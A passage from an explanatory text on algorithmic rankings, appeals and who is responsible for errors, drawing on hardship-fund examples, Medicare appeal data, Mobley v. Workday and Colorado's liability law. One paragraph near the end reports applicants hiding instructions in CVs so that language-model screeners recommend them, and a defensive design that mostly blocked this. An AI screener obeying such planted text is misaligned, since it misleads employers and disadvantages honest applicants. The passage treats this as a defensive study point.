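| Subject | Content of the letter | Use to the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Score and place | 62 out of 100, 230th of 1,000 | Shows how close the case was |
| Cut-off | Staff read the first 200 files, and the 200th scored 64 | Shows how many points were missing |
| Reason for the cut-off | 100 staff hours, at 30 minutes a file | Allows a complaint about staffing as well as the score |
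| Main facts behind the score | Income of £1,900 a month, from a record dated March | Lets the applicant spot a mistake |
| What would have changed the result | An income of £1,700 would have given 65 points and 190th place, with every other application unchanged | Shows whether a mistake mattered |
| Human review | Nobody read the file | Supports a request for a first reading |

In the Austrian case, the Court of Justice held that an organisation cannot meet its duty by handing over a mathematical formula or describing every step in detail. It added that a national court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. The fifth row resembles that kind of explanation.

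The fourth row has to be specific. Thornhill (2026), in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, gives the example of a job applicant whose record shows four months of relevant experience when the employer required twelve. An applicant who knows this can question the record or how the employer applied its requirement. Thornhill, commenting on Colorado's draft rules, also distinguishes the factors behind a score from the organisation's reasons for acting on it. One of the hardship fund's reasons is that it had only 100 hours.

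The applicant still cannot check the claim about 230th place without seeing other people's scores. In the Austrian case, an expert had recommended giving the woman a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so she could test the explanation. The Court of Justice applied the same rule to other people's data as to trade secrets, so a regulator or court decides how much to disclose. A list of 1,000 scores without names would probably reveal little about anyone. The applicant could count the scores above 62, but could not tell whether the fund had scored those people correctly.

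Telling a person about one change that would have altered their result may also leave out the one they need to know about. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, note that many different changes could reverse the same decision, and that an organisation can choose to report a harmless one. An applicant who suspects age discrimination isn't helped by learning that a different income would have changed the result. They need to know whether the same application from a younger person would have ranked in the top 200.

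Huang and Grote propose letting people test several such changes themselves, with help from a case worker who knows the system. The number of tests would have to be limited, because unlimited queries could expose private data or let someone reconstruct the model. But finding discrimination might take several tests. For example, a model that rejects a Black woman might still reject her as a white woman or a Black man, but accept her as a white man. Help from a case worker costs money, and Huang and Grote leave open how much an organisation should have to pay.

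### Why the letter is a poor guide to next year

Huang and Grote distinguish a challenge, which aims to change a past decision, from recourse, which is advice on getting a better decision in future. The fifth row of the letter is reliable only for the past decision, because the other 999 applications were already fixed.

In *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, Jabbari (2026) simulated what happens when rejected people follow advice of this kind. The model and the number of places stayed the same, and everyone who could reach the old cut-off with reasonable effort did so. Only slightly more of them succeeded than if they had done nothing, because their improvements raised the cut-off.

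Advice to aim higher worked better for the people who received it. In one test on Californian income data, with places for 40% of people, 51.4% of those originally rejected got a place when they could make large changes. But the number of places was fixed, so by this figure about three quarters of the people originally accepted lost theirs. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025) similarly found that the best advice for each individual can fail once many people compete for limited places.

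Offering a second chance can hurt people who would have succeeded without it. *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) shows in a theoretical model that an organisation that lets rejected applicants try again by taking an extra step may start demanding that step from applicants just above the old cut-off. For example, a fund that invited near misses to submit a budget plan might soon require one from people it used to accept outright.

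### Correcting one record moves other people

Suppose the applicant's income fell to £1,700 in April, but the fund used the March record. The applicant can see the mistake because the letter happens to mention income. Huang and Grote describe a mortgage applicant whose bank has recorded her debts wrongly. A true explanation about her savings would not reveal the error. They argue that the bank should ask her to confirm its records, which is cheaper and catches mistakes that explanations miss.

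It is best to correct errors in an applicant's information before anyone calculates a score. If staff review only the top 200 cases and a later correction moves an applicant from 230th to 190th place, everyone from 190th to 229th drops one place. The person who was 200th then loses their review, although nothing about their own case has changed.

Corrections can also conflict with each other. Suppose staff read the top 200 cases, and 60 people below the cut-off each prove that they would have come 190th if the fund had corrected only their record. If the fund corrects all 60 records, these people fill places 190 to 249, and only 11 of them are in the top 200. Staff would still not have read the other 49 cases, even though those people's claims were true.

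An organisation therefore needs a rule about how much a challenger must prove. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that justifies another look from evidence that justifies overturning the decision, and require only the first for a challenge. By that standard, the fund should read a file if the correction could plausibly have lifted it above the cut-off. It would be unreasonable to make the applicant show what would have happened if everyone else's files had been corrected too, because only the fund could calculate that.

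### A second look by someone who knows the result

A reviewer who reads the file on appeal may already know that the software gave it a low score and that the fund rejected it, and this can influence the new judgement. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments in which people judged legal cases from testimony with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. When it was wrong, people who gave their verdict before seeing its assessment stayed closer to the testimony than those who saw the assessment first.

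When the AI system was right, seeing its assessment first seemed to improve people's verdicts in one experiment, but the difference was not statistically significant in a second, larger one. This supports asking a second reviewer to read the file and write down a conclusion before seeing the score. The reviewer could then look at the score and explain any change of mind, which would keep some of the benefit that social workers in Colorado got from their scores.

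Even if reviewers cannot see the original score, they can infer that an appealed application was refused, because successful applicants seldom appeal. The fund could mix appeals with ordinary applications so that reviewers do not know which is which, but this would be difficult if the appeal includes the applicant's argument that the first result was wrong.

A ranking compares cases, so a second reviewer can't fully check it by reading one file. They can decide whether the applicant qualifies for a grant, but they would have to read 200 other files to decide whether those people were in greater need. This is less of a problem when there is a fixed standard, as in a claim for medical treatment, than when an employer wants the best of several good candidates.

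### What a successful challenger can get

If a challenge succeeds after the round has ended, taking a grant away from someone else would usually be unfair. The fund can instead read the applicant's file as an extra case, which takes 30 minutes. This gives the applicant the review they missed, but it may not lead to a grant, since only 70 of the original top 200 qualified for one.

The remedy is weaker when no places are left. An employer that has filled its only vacancy cannot give a wrongly rejected applicant the same job. It might offer an interview for the next vacancy, or pay compensation if the law provides for it. A family that needed emergency help in May may also have little use for a successful appeal in November.

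Correcting one case can leave the cause of the error in place. If the March income records were out of date for everyone, the fund should rerun the ranking with newer records and look for other people who would have moved above the cut-off, including any who did not challenge their ranking.

### How often appeals succeed

The best figures on the use of appeals come from US health insurance, specifically Medicare Advantage. These are private plans within Medicare, the public programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Members often need the insurer's approval before treatment (prior authorization). Some insurers use AI to review these requests, but the figures combine those decisions with others, so they show how people use appeals but not how well any particular ranking works.

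Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a US health policy research organisation. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those they reconsidered. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives figures for 2025 and also covers Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, and the insurance marketplace created by the Affordable Care Act.

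*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers requests for skilled nursing care after a hospital stay. A companion report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers two other kinds of care. The table shows the results of both.

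| Requests | Share of denials appealed | Share of appeals that reversed the denial |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all insurers, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, largest insurers, 2025 | – | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, largest insurers, 2025 | – | 47% |
| ACA marketplace, largest insurers, 2025 | – | 43% |
| Skilled nursing care, 19 insurers, June 2024 | 18% | 95% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation, 19 insurers, June 2024 | – | 43% |
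| Long-term care hospitals, 19 insurers, June 2024 | – | 36% |

The 2025 figures cover only the largest insurers and leave out urgent requests, so the first two rows do not show that appeals became less successful.

People who appeal are not a random sample of those denied, so the first row doesn't show that four in five denials were wrong. Appeals reversed about 9% of all denials in 2024, and nobody appealed 88.5% of them. From the appeal figures alone, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9%, if none of the unappealed denials would have been reversed, to 98%, if all of them would have been.

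HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* estimates that 13% of denied prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The estimate comes from an expert review of a random sample of 250 denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. That year, people appealed 7.5% of denials and won more than eight in ten appeals, so appeals reversed a little over 6% of denials. This suggests that many wrong denials stood, though the 13% and 6% figures measure different things. An appeal can succeed because the doctor adds a missing document, and the first decision may still have been reasonable on the evidence available.

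Reversal rates also depend on who hears the appeal. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Medicaid managed care and the ACA marketplace have no such automatic review. According to KFF, the inspector general suggested that this step makes insurers examine appeals more closely. For inpatient rehabilitation, the reversal rate ranged from 14% to 86% across insurers. A low rate could mean that an insurer's first decisions are good or that it reviews appeals poorly.

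A very high rate of reversals on appeal is a strong reason to investigate. NaviHealth, a contractor that handled half of the skilled nursing requests, denied 14% of them, and insurers reversed 97% of its denials on appeal. Missing documents could explain some of the reversals, but the contractor could have asked for them before denying the requests. Even patients who won their appeals may have waited longer for care.

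### What appeals cost the first review

Appeals take up the same staff time that determines the cut-off. If 11.5% of the 800 applicants whose files were not read appealed to the hardship fund, staff would need 46 of their 100 hours to read those 92 files. Without extra money, they could then read only the top 108 files in the first round instead of 200.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on who appeals. Of the 800 unread cases, 30 qualify for a grant. If those 30 people appeal at the same rate as everyone else, the 92 appeals will include three or four of them, about as many as 92 random checks would find. Staff would have found more in the 92 first reviews they gave up, for places 109 to 200. About 35% of the top 200 cases qualify and 9% of the next 200, so the rate for those places is probably between the two. Even at 9%, the fund would miss about eight qualifying cases to find three or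 four.

Appeals could do better if people know things about their cases that the model doesn't. An applicant who has just received an eviction notice has more reason to appeal than one who applied just in case. But the fund would need a separate budget for appeals. Otherwise, each successful challenge would leave less for people still waiting for a first review.

### Human judgement only on appeal

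In *How AI can learn from the law*, Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023) propose that software make the first decision and a person review it only on appeal. They argue that this saves expert time, avoids adding human errors to decisions that software makes better, and gives the people affected a voice. Their example is a kidney-allocation algorithm that takes distance into account. A patient in Hawaii could explain why the unusually long journey from the mainland justifies an exception.

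The proposal borrows several details from American courts. A reviewer might correct only clear errors on technical matters, such as whether an X-ray shows a suspicious spot, but consider questions of fairness afresh. A specialised team could look at many appeals together and notice patterns that no single case reveals. This would suit the hardship fund, where reviewers might take one outdated income record for an accident but would suspect a fault in the system if they saw fifty.

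For rankings, the proposal has an advantage over reviewing only the top of the list because it gives people below the cut-off a way to reach a human reviewer. But they have to ask for the review, which the child whose referral nobody investigated cannot do. The Medicare Advantage figures also show that few people appeal even after a specific denial of care, although they often have a doctor who could appeal for them.

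The people who need an appeal most may find it hardest to make one. Insurers denied 40% of skilled nursing requests from nursing home residents, compared with 11% of those from other patients. If frail residents appeal less readily than others, reviewing only appealed cases would protect them least. Cohen and colleagues recognise that a right to appeal may go unused, and suggest free "appeal assistants" or even payments to people who win. To limit the number of appeals, they also suggest penalising frivolous ones, letting reviewers choose which cases to hear, or charging fees, though a fee would deter the people who apply to a hardship fund.

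Appeals also correct only mistakes that someone wants corrected. If the fund let its software approve the top 200 applications, 130 people who did not qualify would receive grants, and they would be unlikely to appeal. In a fraud investigation, the 130 people wrongly placed at the top would have good reason to appeal, but they would first face an accusation that no person had checked.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that there is little direct evidence comparing different ways of combining people and software. Their argument is most persuasive where everyone affected receives a decision, can understand it and can appeal without much effort or delay. A ranking that leaves most cases unread often leaves some people without a decision.

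## Who is responsible for which error

An appeal can correct a mistake without anyone deciding who made it, but a court, a manager or a public inquiry often has to decide that too. In the worked example, the agency missed 44 of the 100 cases that needed action. Reviewers read 14 of these but did not recognise that they needed action. Another 18 ranked between 201st and 400th, so staff would have read them if they had been able to review 400 cases. The remaining 12 ranked below 400th.

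Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) write in *Don't blame me* that a person is usually morally responsible for an outcome only if their actions contributed to it and they understood the situation well enough. It is also fair to ask whether they had a reasonable alternative. The table applies these three tests to the missed cases.

| Missed cases | Who had control | Who knew, or could have found out | What they could have done |
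|---|---|---|---|
| 14 read and not recognised | The reviewer, within the time the manager allowed | The reviewer, who had the file | Read more carefully, or ask for more time |
| 18 ranked 201st to 400th | Whoever set the staff hours and the cut-off, and the developer of the ranking | Anyone who checked a sample below the cut-off | Pay for 100 more hours, or improve the ranking |
| 12 ranked below 400th | The deployer and developer, who chose the target and the data | The developer through testing, the deployer through random checks | Correct the target or the data, if either was at fault |

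### The 14 cases a reviewer read

A missed case does not prove that the reviewer was careless, even though the reviewer had the file, could have acted on it, and is the obvious person to question. Suppose seven equally careful reviewers each read ten of the 70 cases that needed action, and each has a 20% chance of missing any one of them. They will miss two each on average, but there is about a one in five chance that at least one reviewer will miss five or more, and a manager who disciplined that reviewer would be punishing bad luck.

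The manager also shares control over these 14 cases, having allowed 30 minutes for each. Patent examiners granted more patents, and probably weaker ones, when promotions cut the time they were allowed per application, so the people who set those limits are responsible for some of the examiners' mistakes.

To sort the 14 cases by cause, the agency could mix them with other files and give them to reviewers who don't know the outcomes. Some reviewers would have 30 minutes per file and others an hour. If most reviewers recognise a case within 30 minutes, the original reviewer probably should have too. If most need the hour, the time limit is a better explanation. If most miss it even with an hour, the evidence may not be in the file, or the agency's guidance may be unclear.

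This test would still leave some doubt. A reviewer may have spent ten minutes on one file to spend fifty on a harder one. That could have been a sensible choice under a limit someone else set, but it would still look like carelessness in the first file.

### The 18 cases just below the cut-off

No reviewer is responsible for missing these 18 cases, since nobody gave them the files. If the manager had increased staff hours from 100 to 200, reviewers would have read all 18 and recognised about 14. Each additional case found would have taken about seven hours, compared with the current average of less than two.

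A manager might reasonably decide that seven hours is too much to spend on a small grant. That decision would be much harder to defend if each missed case involved a child in danger. Either way, someone owes an explanation, and the city council owes part of it if it fixed the budget. Shortening the reviews instead would hardly have helped.

The manager could not have known which people below the cut-off needed action, but could have found out that some did. A manager who never ordered a random check can't convincingly claim not to have known. But 80 checks would take 40 of the agency's 100 hours, so a small agency has a better excuse than a large one.

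### The 12 cases further down

Adding staff would be an expensive remedy here, because reading the last 600 files would take another 300 hours and find about ten cases, or roughly 30 hours per case. It makes more sense to ask why the model ranked these cases so low.

The deployer may have chosen or accepted the wrong target, as US health systems did when they used a score that predicted spending instead of need. The data may have been wrong, as when Allegheny County's software returned zeros for families with long histories. Or the available records may have contained nothing that distinguished these 12 cases from the hundreds that needed no action.

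The agency can test the first two explanations by correcting the data or changing the target, then ranking the cases again. If the 12 cases stay near the bottom, the third explanation becomes more likely, and the developer may have done nothing wrong. The agency would still have to justify why it relied on a ranking that could not detect such cases and gave those people no other way to reach a reviewer.

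### Why the shares overlap

It would be convenient to give each actor a percentage of the 44 missed cases. The table shows why this is difficult.

| Change to the worked example | Cases found | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | – |
| Perfect reviewers | 70 | 14 |
| Perfect ranking | 80 | 24 |
| Enough staff to read all 1,000 files for 30 minutes each | 80 | 24 |
| Perfect ranking and perfect reviewers | 100 | 44 |

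A perfect ranking and unlimited staff would each find 24 more cases, and they could be the same 24. If so, the developer and the manager could each truthfully say that an improvement on the other's side would have found them. Finding six other cases would take both a perfect ranking and perfect reviewers, because the model ranked them too low and the reviewers would have missed them even if they had seen them. Any exact split of responsibility therefore depends on which improvement someone imagines first. What each actor knew and could reasonably have done with the resources available is a better basis for judgement than a percentage.

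### Whether there is a responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that anyone is fully responsible in cases like these. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what such a machine will do, so it seems unfair to hold either responsible for it.

This describes any one of the 12 lowest-ranked cases fairly well, since nobody foresaw that this particular person would come 700th. It is much less convincing for the total number of missed cases. An agency that has tested its ranking knows it will miss roughly 30 cases in every round, though not which ones. Someone accepted that rate and can be responsible for accepting it. Similarly, a road authority sets a speed limit knowing that some people will die at that speed, but not who.

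Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci later divided the problem into four gaps, which *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) summarises. In a culpability gap, nobody can be blamed. In moral and public accountability gaps, nobody can explain why something happened. In an active responsibility gap, nobody is in a position to prevent the harm.

A culpability gap may be unavoidable for people whose need did not appear in any record. The other gaps seem easier to close. If nobody can explain why there are 200 places, probably nobody wrote down a reason. If nobody was in a position to catch errors below the cut-off, the agency could have given someone that job. An agency that ranked its cases on paper could make the same management mistakes.

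The problem of many hands, the difficulty of identifying who is responsible when many people contribute to a decision, is a more serious obstacle. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described it in 1980, with governments in mind. Thompson argued for judging officials by their own contributions, rather than holding only the person at the top or only the organisation as a whole responsible. The division of the 44 cases follows that approach, which requires records of who set the hours, the target and the cut-off.

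### When the reviewer takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when a larger system fails. Elish compares this to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the people inside. The human operator similarly shields the technology and the organisation behind it.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which compares AI with earlier technological disasters, gives the example of a medical chatbot that recommends a dangerous combination of drugs. When the nurse assigned to check the chatbot misses the error, people blame the nurse. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a reviewer at a loan company approves 300 proposals a day from an AI agent to freeze customers' accounts. In an eight-hour day, that leaves 96 seconds for each proposal.

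*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that the company remains accountable for the frozen accounts under EU and Indian data protection law, whatever the reviewer approved. It would fix the problem earlier, when the software relied on its own inference about the customer. The argument rests on the statutes, and the book notes that no court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation that uses an AI agent and the person who reviews its proposals.

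A reviewer blamed for the 30 unread cases in the worked example would clearly be a moral crumple zone. The other 14 cases are less clear. A reviewer who had 96 seconds and no access to the file had little chance of preventing the error. But a reviewer who had 30 minutes, the whole file and the authority to act, and still skipped the page with the decisive evidence, did something wrong, and Elish's idea should not be used to excuse it.

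Faas and colleagues tested how people judge their own responsibility when software limits their choices. They asked 274 online participants to supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Depending on their group, participants could choose from all six possible actions in each emergency, or only from the four, two or one that an AI system had not blocked as unsafe. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

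Participants who had only one option felt less responsible for the crash than the others, but they did not hold the developer more responsible. Participants were not asked about the organisation that deployed the drone, and their feelings of responsibility may be mistaken.

People with two options felt about as responsible as people with six. This suggests that a recruiter choosing from a short list of candidates may feel fully responsible for the result, even though software removed hundreds of others. If so, the recruiter's willingness to accept the blame would be poor evidence that they deserve it.

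### The case for holding the signatory responsible

On an older and simpler view, a professional who signs a decision must answer for it. A doctor who signs a denial of treatment cannot excuse it by saying that a computer prepared it. The best reason for this rule is that without it, nobody checks. Careful reading takes effort, and reviewers who can always blame the ranking or the workload face no penalty for skipping it.

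The rule could also protect reviewers from unreasonable demands. A doctor who expects to answer for 60,000 denials in a month has a strong reason to refuse to sign them. Senior managers seldom see the files, so a refusal may be their first sign that the workload is impossible.

But this works only if the doctor can refuse without being dismissed. Personal blame can also push reviewers towards whichever choice is easier to defend afterwards. And a signature rule doesn't protect the 30 people whose files nobody signed. But someone decided to give the agency 100 hours, and someone approved the model's target. If signing for a decision makes people more careful, whoever made those decisions should have to sign for them too.

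Crootof and colleagues offer a way to reconcile this view with Elish's. A reviewer whose job is to correct errors needs time, information and the power to change the result, while one whose job is to be accountable may need only a name and a professional licence. An organisation creates a moral crumple zone when it hires someone to be accountable but says their job is to correct errors. Requiring it to state the reviewer's job in advance would make it easier to tell whether blaming the reviewer was fair.

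Crootof and colleagues also warn of what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into the trap when they add a person to supply whatever an algorithm lacks, assuming that the strengths of each will combine and overlooking the new problems that arise when people and machines work together. Crootof and colleagues want regulators to set rules for the whole system, as they do for railways and nuclear reactors.

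### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, goes further and argues that oversight rules can do harm. In Green's reading, most research suggests that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London, for example, thought matches from a live facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they were. Requiring human review then reassures the public without making the tool much safer. It also moves accountability from agency leaders, who chose the system, to frontline staff, who have little power over it.

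One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider its scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion and received a written list of concerns about the tool. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

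Green finds this reasoning contradictory. If a score may only support conclusions that the judge would have reached anyway, there is no reason to use it. If it is supposed to improve sentences, it has to influence them, and then the judge's discretion might not remove its errors. Green says that leaders who do not trust a tool without frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it.

Part of this argument now looks too strong, given the results of the Colorado trial and the errors that Allegheny County's screeners caught, which Green acknowledges. But its point about accountability does not depend on how good the reviewers are. Even perfect reviewers would have left 30 of the 100 cases unread, and an agency that answered criticism by pointing to its reviewers would be avoiding the question.

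Green proposes institutional oversight as a remedy. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review and approve that justification through a democratic process. In the worked example, the agency's leaders would have to defend the 200 places and the 30 minutes before anyone applied.

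However, approval in advance can't be enough. Amsterdam tested its welfare model with unusual care, and the model still failed in a live pilot. Leaders could also use approval as a new excuse, answering every later complaint by saying that the council had agreed. A private employer has no electorate to ask, so most hiring would need some other forum, such as a court.

### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case on this concerns Workday, whose software many large employers use to receive and screen job applications. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's screening tools and that all of them rejected him. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later.

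US discrimination law applies to employers, and in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Workday argued that it only sells software. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the main federal claims continue because the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. An employer that lets a vendor's software reject candidates or advance them to an interview has delegated one of its traditional functions. The vendor can then be liable as the employer's agent, whether a person or a program rejects the candidates.

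Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical. Suppose a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers who buy it don't know. The employers did not intend to discriminate, so if the law does not cover the vendor, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination. Lin held that the law closes this responsibility gap because the term "agent" covers such a vendor.

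The ruling in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* is limited because the court had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true, and it relied on the allegation that Workday's software does more than apply an employer's criteria mechanically. A vendor whose program only checks for a nursing licence would have a much better defence. Judge Lin also found that Mobley had not shown that Workday intended employers to use its tools to discriminate, and dismissed a claim that it had aided discrimination under California law.

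In an earlier case, *Miller v. Maxwell's International*, a federal appeals court held that individual supervisors are not personally liable under two of these statutes. It reasoned that an employer that has to pay damages will quickly correct the employee responsible. This answers the worry that nobody will check a decision unless the person who signs it is liable, but only if the employer finds out about the mistake, and employers rarely learn that they wrongly rejected someone. Lin declined to extend the protection to Workday, which is not an individual with limited resources and, on Mobley's account, is not under its customers' tight control.

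In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed people to join the age discrimination claim as a group. In June 2026 she ruled that California law can apply to Workday even when the applicant and the job are outside the state, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She also let Mobley's side argue that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in employment. Workday says the claims are false and that its tools consider only job qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

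On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim, and to refuse to let applicants sue as a class over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000. Two companies built the three features in dispute, and each employer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Each employer's recruiters then decide whom to reject, so Workday argues that a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent.

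This defence relies on the problem of many hands. It may be a good defence, because if an employer never switched the tool on, the tool cannot have harmed its applicants. But applicants can't tell whether software ranked them, and Workday and its customers hold the records that would show whether it did. If each applicant has to prove this separately, few will find a lawsuit worth the cost.

Workday also points out that applicants report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used one of the features and nearly 500 that did not. This proves little either way, because most job applications are rejected. Testing whether the features discriminate would require comparing rejection rates for similar applicants of different ages or races. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained does not include it.

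Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone, or whether Workday was in fact its customers' agent.

### How Colorado divides the fault

The court in the Workday case has to apply statutes from the 1960s to the 1990s to software vendors, but the Colorado General Assembly has written a rule specifically for such vendors. Under its law on automated decisions, either a developer or a deployer can be liable when software materially influences a decision that breaks the state's discrimination laws. Courts must divide the fault between them according to how much each contributed to the violation.

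A developer is liable only if the deployer used the software in a way the developer had intended, documented, marketed, configured or agreed to in a contract. Suppose an employer buys a tool for ranking job applicants and uses it to choose whom to dismiss. If the developer never offered it for that purpose, the employer alone would be liable for the dismissals. If the employer uses the tool as the manual describes and the tool unlawfully ranks women lower, both the employer and the developer may be at fault.

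Developers must also tell deployers about the software's known limitations, the kinds of data used to train it, and how to monitor it and review its output. This should make it easier to establish who knew what. An employer that ignored a written warning, or a developer that left out a known fault, will find it hard to blame the other.

The law also voids contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination. Without this rule, a large vendor could require every small employer to cover the vendor's share, and the division of fault would not determine who pays. Both sides may still buy insurance, and a developer that met its duty to inform deployers can keep such a term for uses it never intended.

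Dividing the fault may reduce the amount a rejected applicant receives. Suppose a court awards $100,000 and assigns 60% of the fault to a developer that has gone bankrupt. The new law does not make the employer pay the developer's share, so unless existing law does, the applicant receives only $40,000.

This division assigns no share of liability to the recruiter. A careless review counts towards the employer's share, so the employer cannot reduce its liability in court by blaming the recruiter, though it could still discipline them. The rule also covers only unlawful discrimination. It would give no claim to someone ranked 230th whose file went unread because the organisation had too few staff, if the shortage affected everyone alike.

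### Hiring software from several suppliers

Dividing fault between one developer and one deployer is already difficult, and a hiring system often involves more companies. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, describe systems in which different companies provide the training data, the program that reads CVs, the ranking model and the platform. They argue that discrimination can come from the way these parts interact, even when each part seems fair by itself.

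In a hypothetical case, one company's program extracts employment dates from CVs and gets 95% of them right, but most of its failures involve people who took a career break. Another company's ranking model treats a missing date as no experience. The employer reads only the top tenth of the list, so it rejects nearly everyone whose dates are missing, mostly parents and carers, without an interview. The first company can point to its accuracy, and the second to good results on complete records. The employer can say that it followed the manual.

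Zhao and Wei found that scores for a recruitment system's final output can hide failures at earlier stages, so tests of the final shortlist might not reveal the cause of an error. Employers often have no access to those earlier stages because vendors provide summaries instead of full documentation. According to Sharma and Molamohammadi, employers are legally responsible for software they cannot inspect, while vendors know little about how each employer uses it.

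New York City's law on automated hiring tools makes this imbalance worse. It requires employers to publish an annual bias audit but places no duties on vendors, which can cite trade secrets to avoid taking part in the audit. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research in which only 5% of employers had posted the required reports. Some of the others may have concluded that the law did not cover them, so the figure does not show how many broke it.

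Sharma and Molamohammadi also claim that no single company could see enough to audit the combined system, even if all of them cooperated. This seems too pessimistic. If the suppliers cooperated, the employer could send matched test applications, with and without a career break, through the whole system and then examine what each part did to them. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend audits of the complete system. The greater difficulty is that suppliers often have no duty to cooperate.

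Responsibility can still be fairly clear when one party had an easy way to prevent the error. Some applicants hide instructions in their CVs that tell a language model to recommend them. Roy and colleagues found that such instructions could succeed about 96% of the time, but less than 6% of the time with the same models when the screening system marked the CV as evidence and stated who was allowed to change the rules. If an applicant loses an interview to someone who used this trick, the person who cheated is the first to blame. But whoever built the screening system, whether the vendor or an employer that wrote its own prompts, is also responsible for leaving out a simple safeguard.

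## Designs that leave more of the decision open to review

In the worked example, the agency's staff read cases from the top of the ranking until they run out of hours, which leaves 800 people's cases unread. Random checks and appeals reach only some of these people. If the ranking sets only the reading order, with no cut-off, as with the CV sorter, staff still have to read every case. Other designs arrange the same kinds of model and staff differently.

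### Checking the cases a model would reject

The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large Spanish charity, has people read the applications that its software flags for rejection. It funds biomedical research in Spain and Portugal with grants of up to €1 million. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. Three language models, trained on earlier proposals and their peer-review scores, each sort a new proposal into one of three classes. If all three put it in the lowest class, the foundation sends it to two evaluators who know the programme well. The foundation rejects the proposal at this stage only if both evaluators dismiss it. If either has a reasonable doubt about the flag, the proposal goes to full peer review with the unflagged ones.

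The foundation first ran the models in 2022 alongside its normal process, without letting them affect any applicant. The evaluators confirmed 86 of the 116 flags, including one on a proposal that the normal process later funded. They also dismissed one of the 13 unflagged proposals included in the test, and it won a grant too. Both projects were unlike those that usually succeed. No model had flagged the second, so a quick reading may miss unusual work even without a model's influence.

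Peer reviewers often disagree. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 4,000 social science proposals in which the correlation between reviewers' scores was only 0.2. A proposal that won in one round might have lost with different reviewers, so it is hard to say how much a lost grant matters.

The table covers the trial and three later rounds. The last two rows come from "la Caixa" Foundation's *Results of the Call* (2025) and its 2026 edition. The number of flags for 2025 comes from *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, Briefly's digest of a *Nature* news story.

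| Round | Proposals | Flagged | Rescued by evaluators | Rejected after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial only) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86 |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 |
| 2026 | 800 | – | – | 78 |

The evaluators rescued between 26% and 38% of the flagged proposals, so they do not confirm every flag. None of the 30 they rescued in the trial reached an interview in the normal process. One of the 35 rescued in 2023 did, but it won no grant. This is weak evidence that the flags were right, because the programme funds so few applications that 35 average proposals would have won only about two grants.

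Flagging proposals saves reviewers a modest amount of work. According to *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026), a flagged proposal gets two quick reviews, while full peer review requires three detailed ones. The 76 rejections in 2025 therefore spared reviewers at least 228 detailed reviews, about a tenth of what 714 proposals would have needed, but the process required 244 quick ones. Several evaluators doubted that this was worth the effort. The foundation replied that any reduction helps, and that larger funders could save more.

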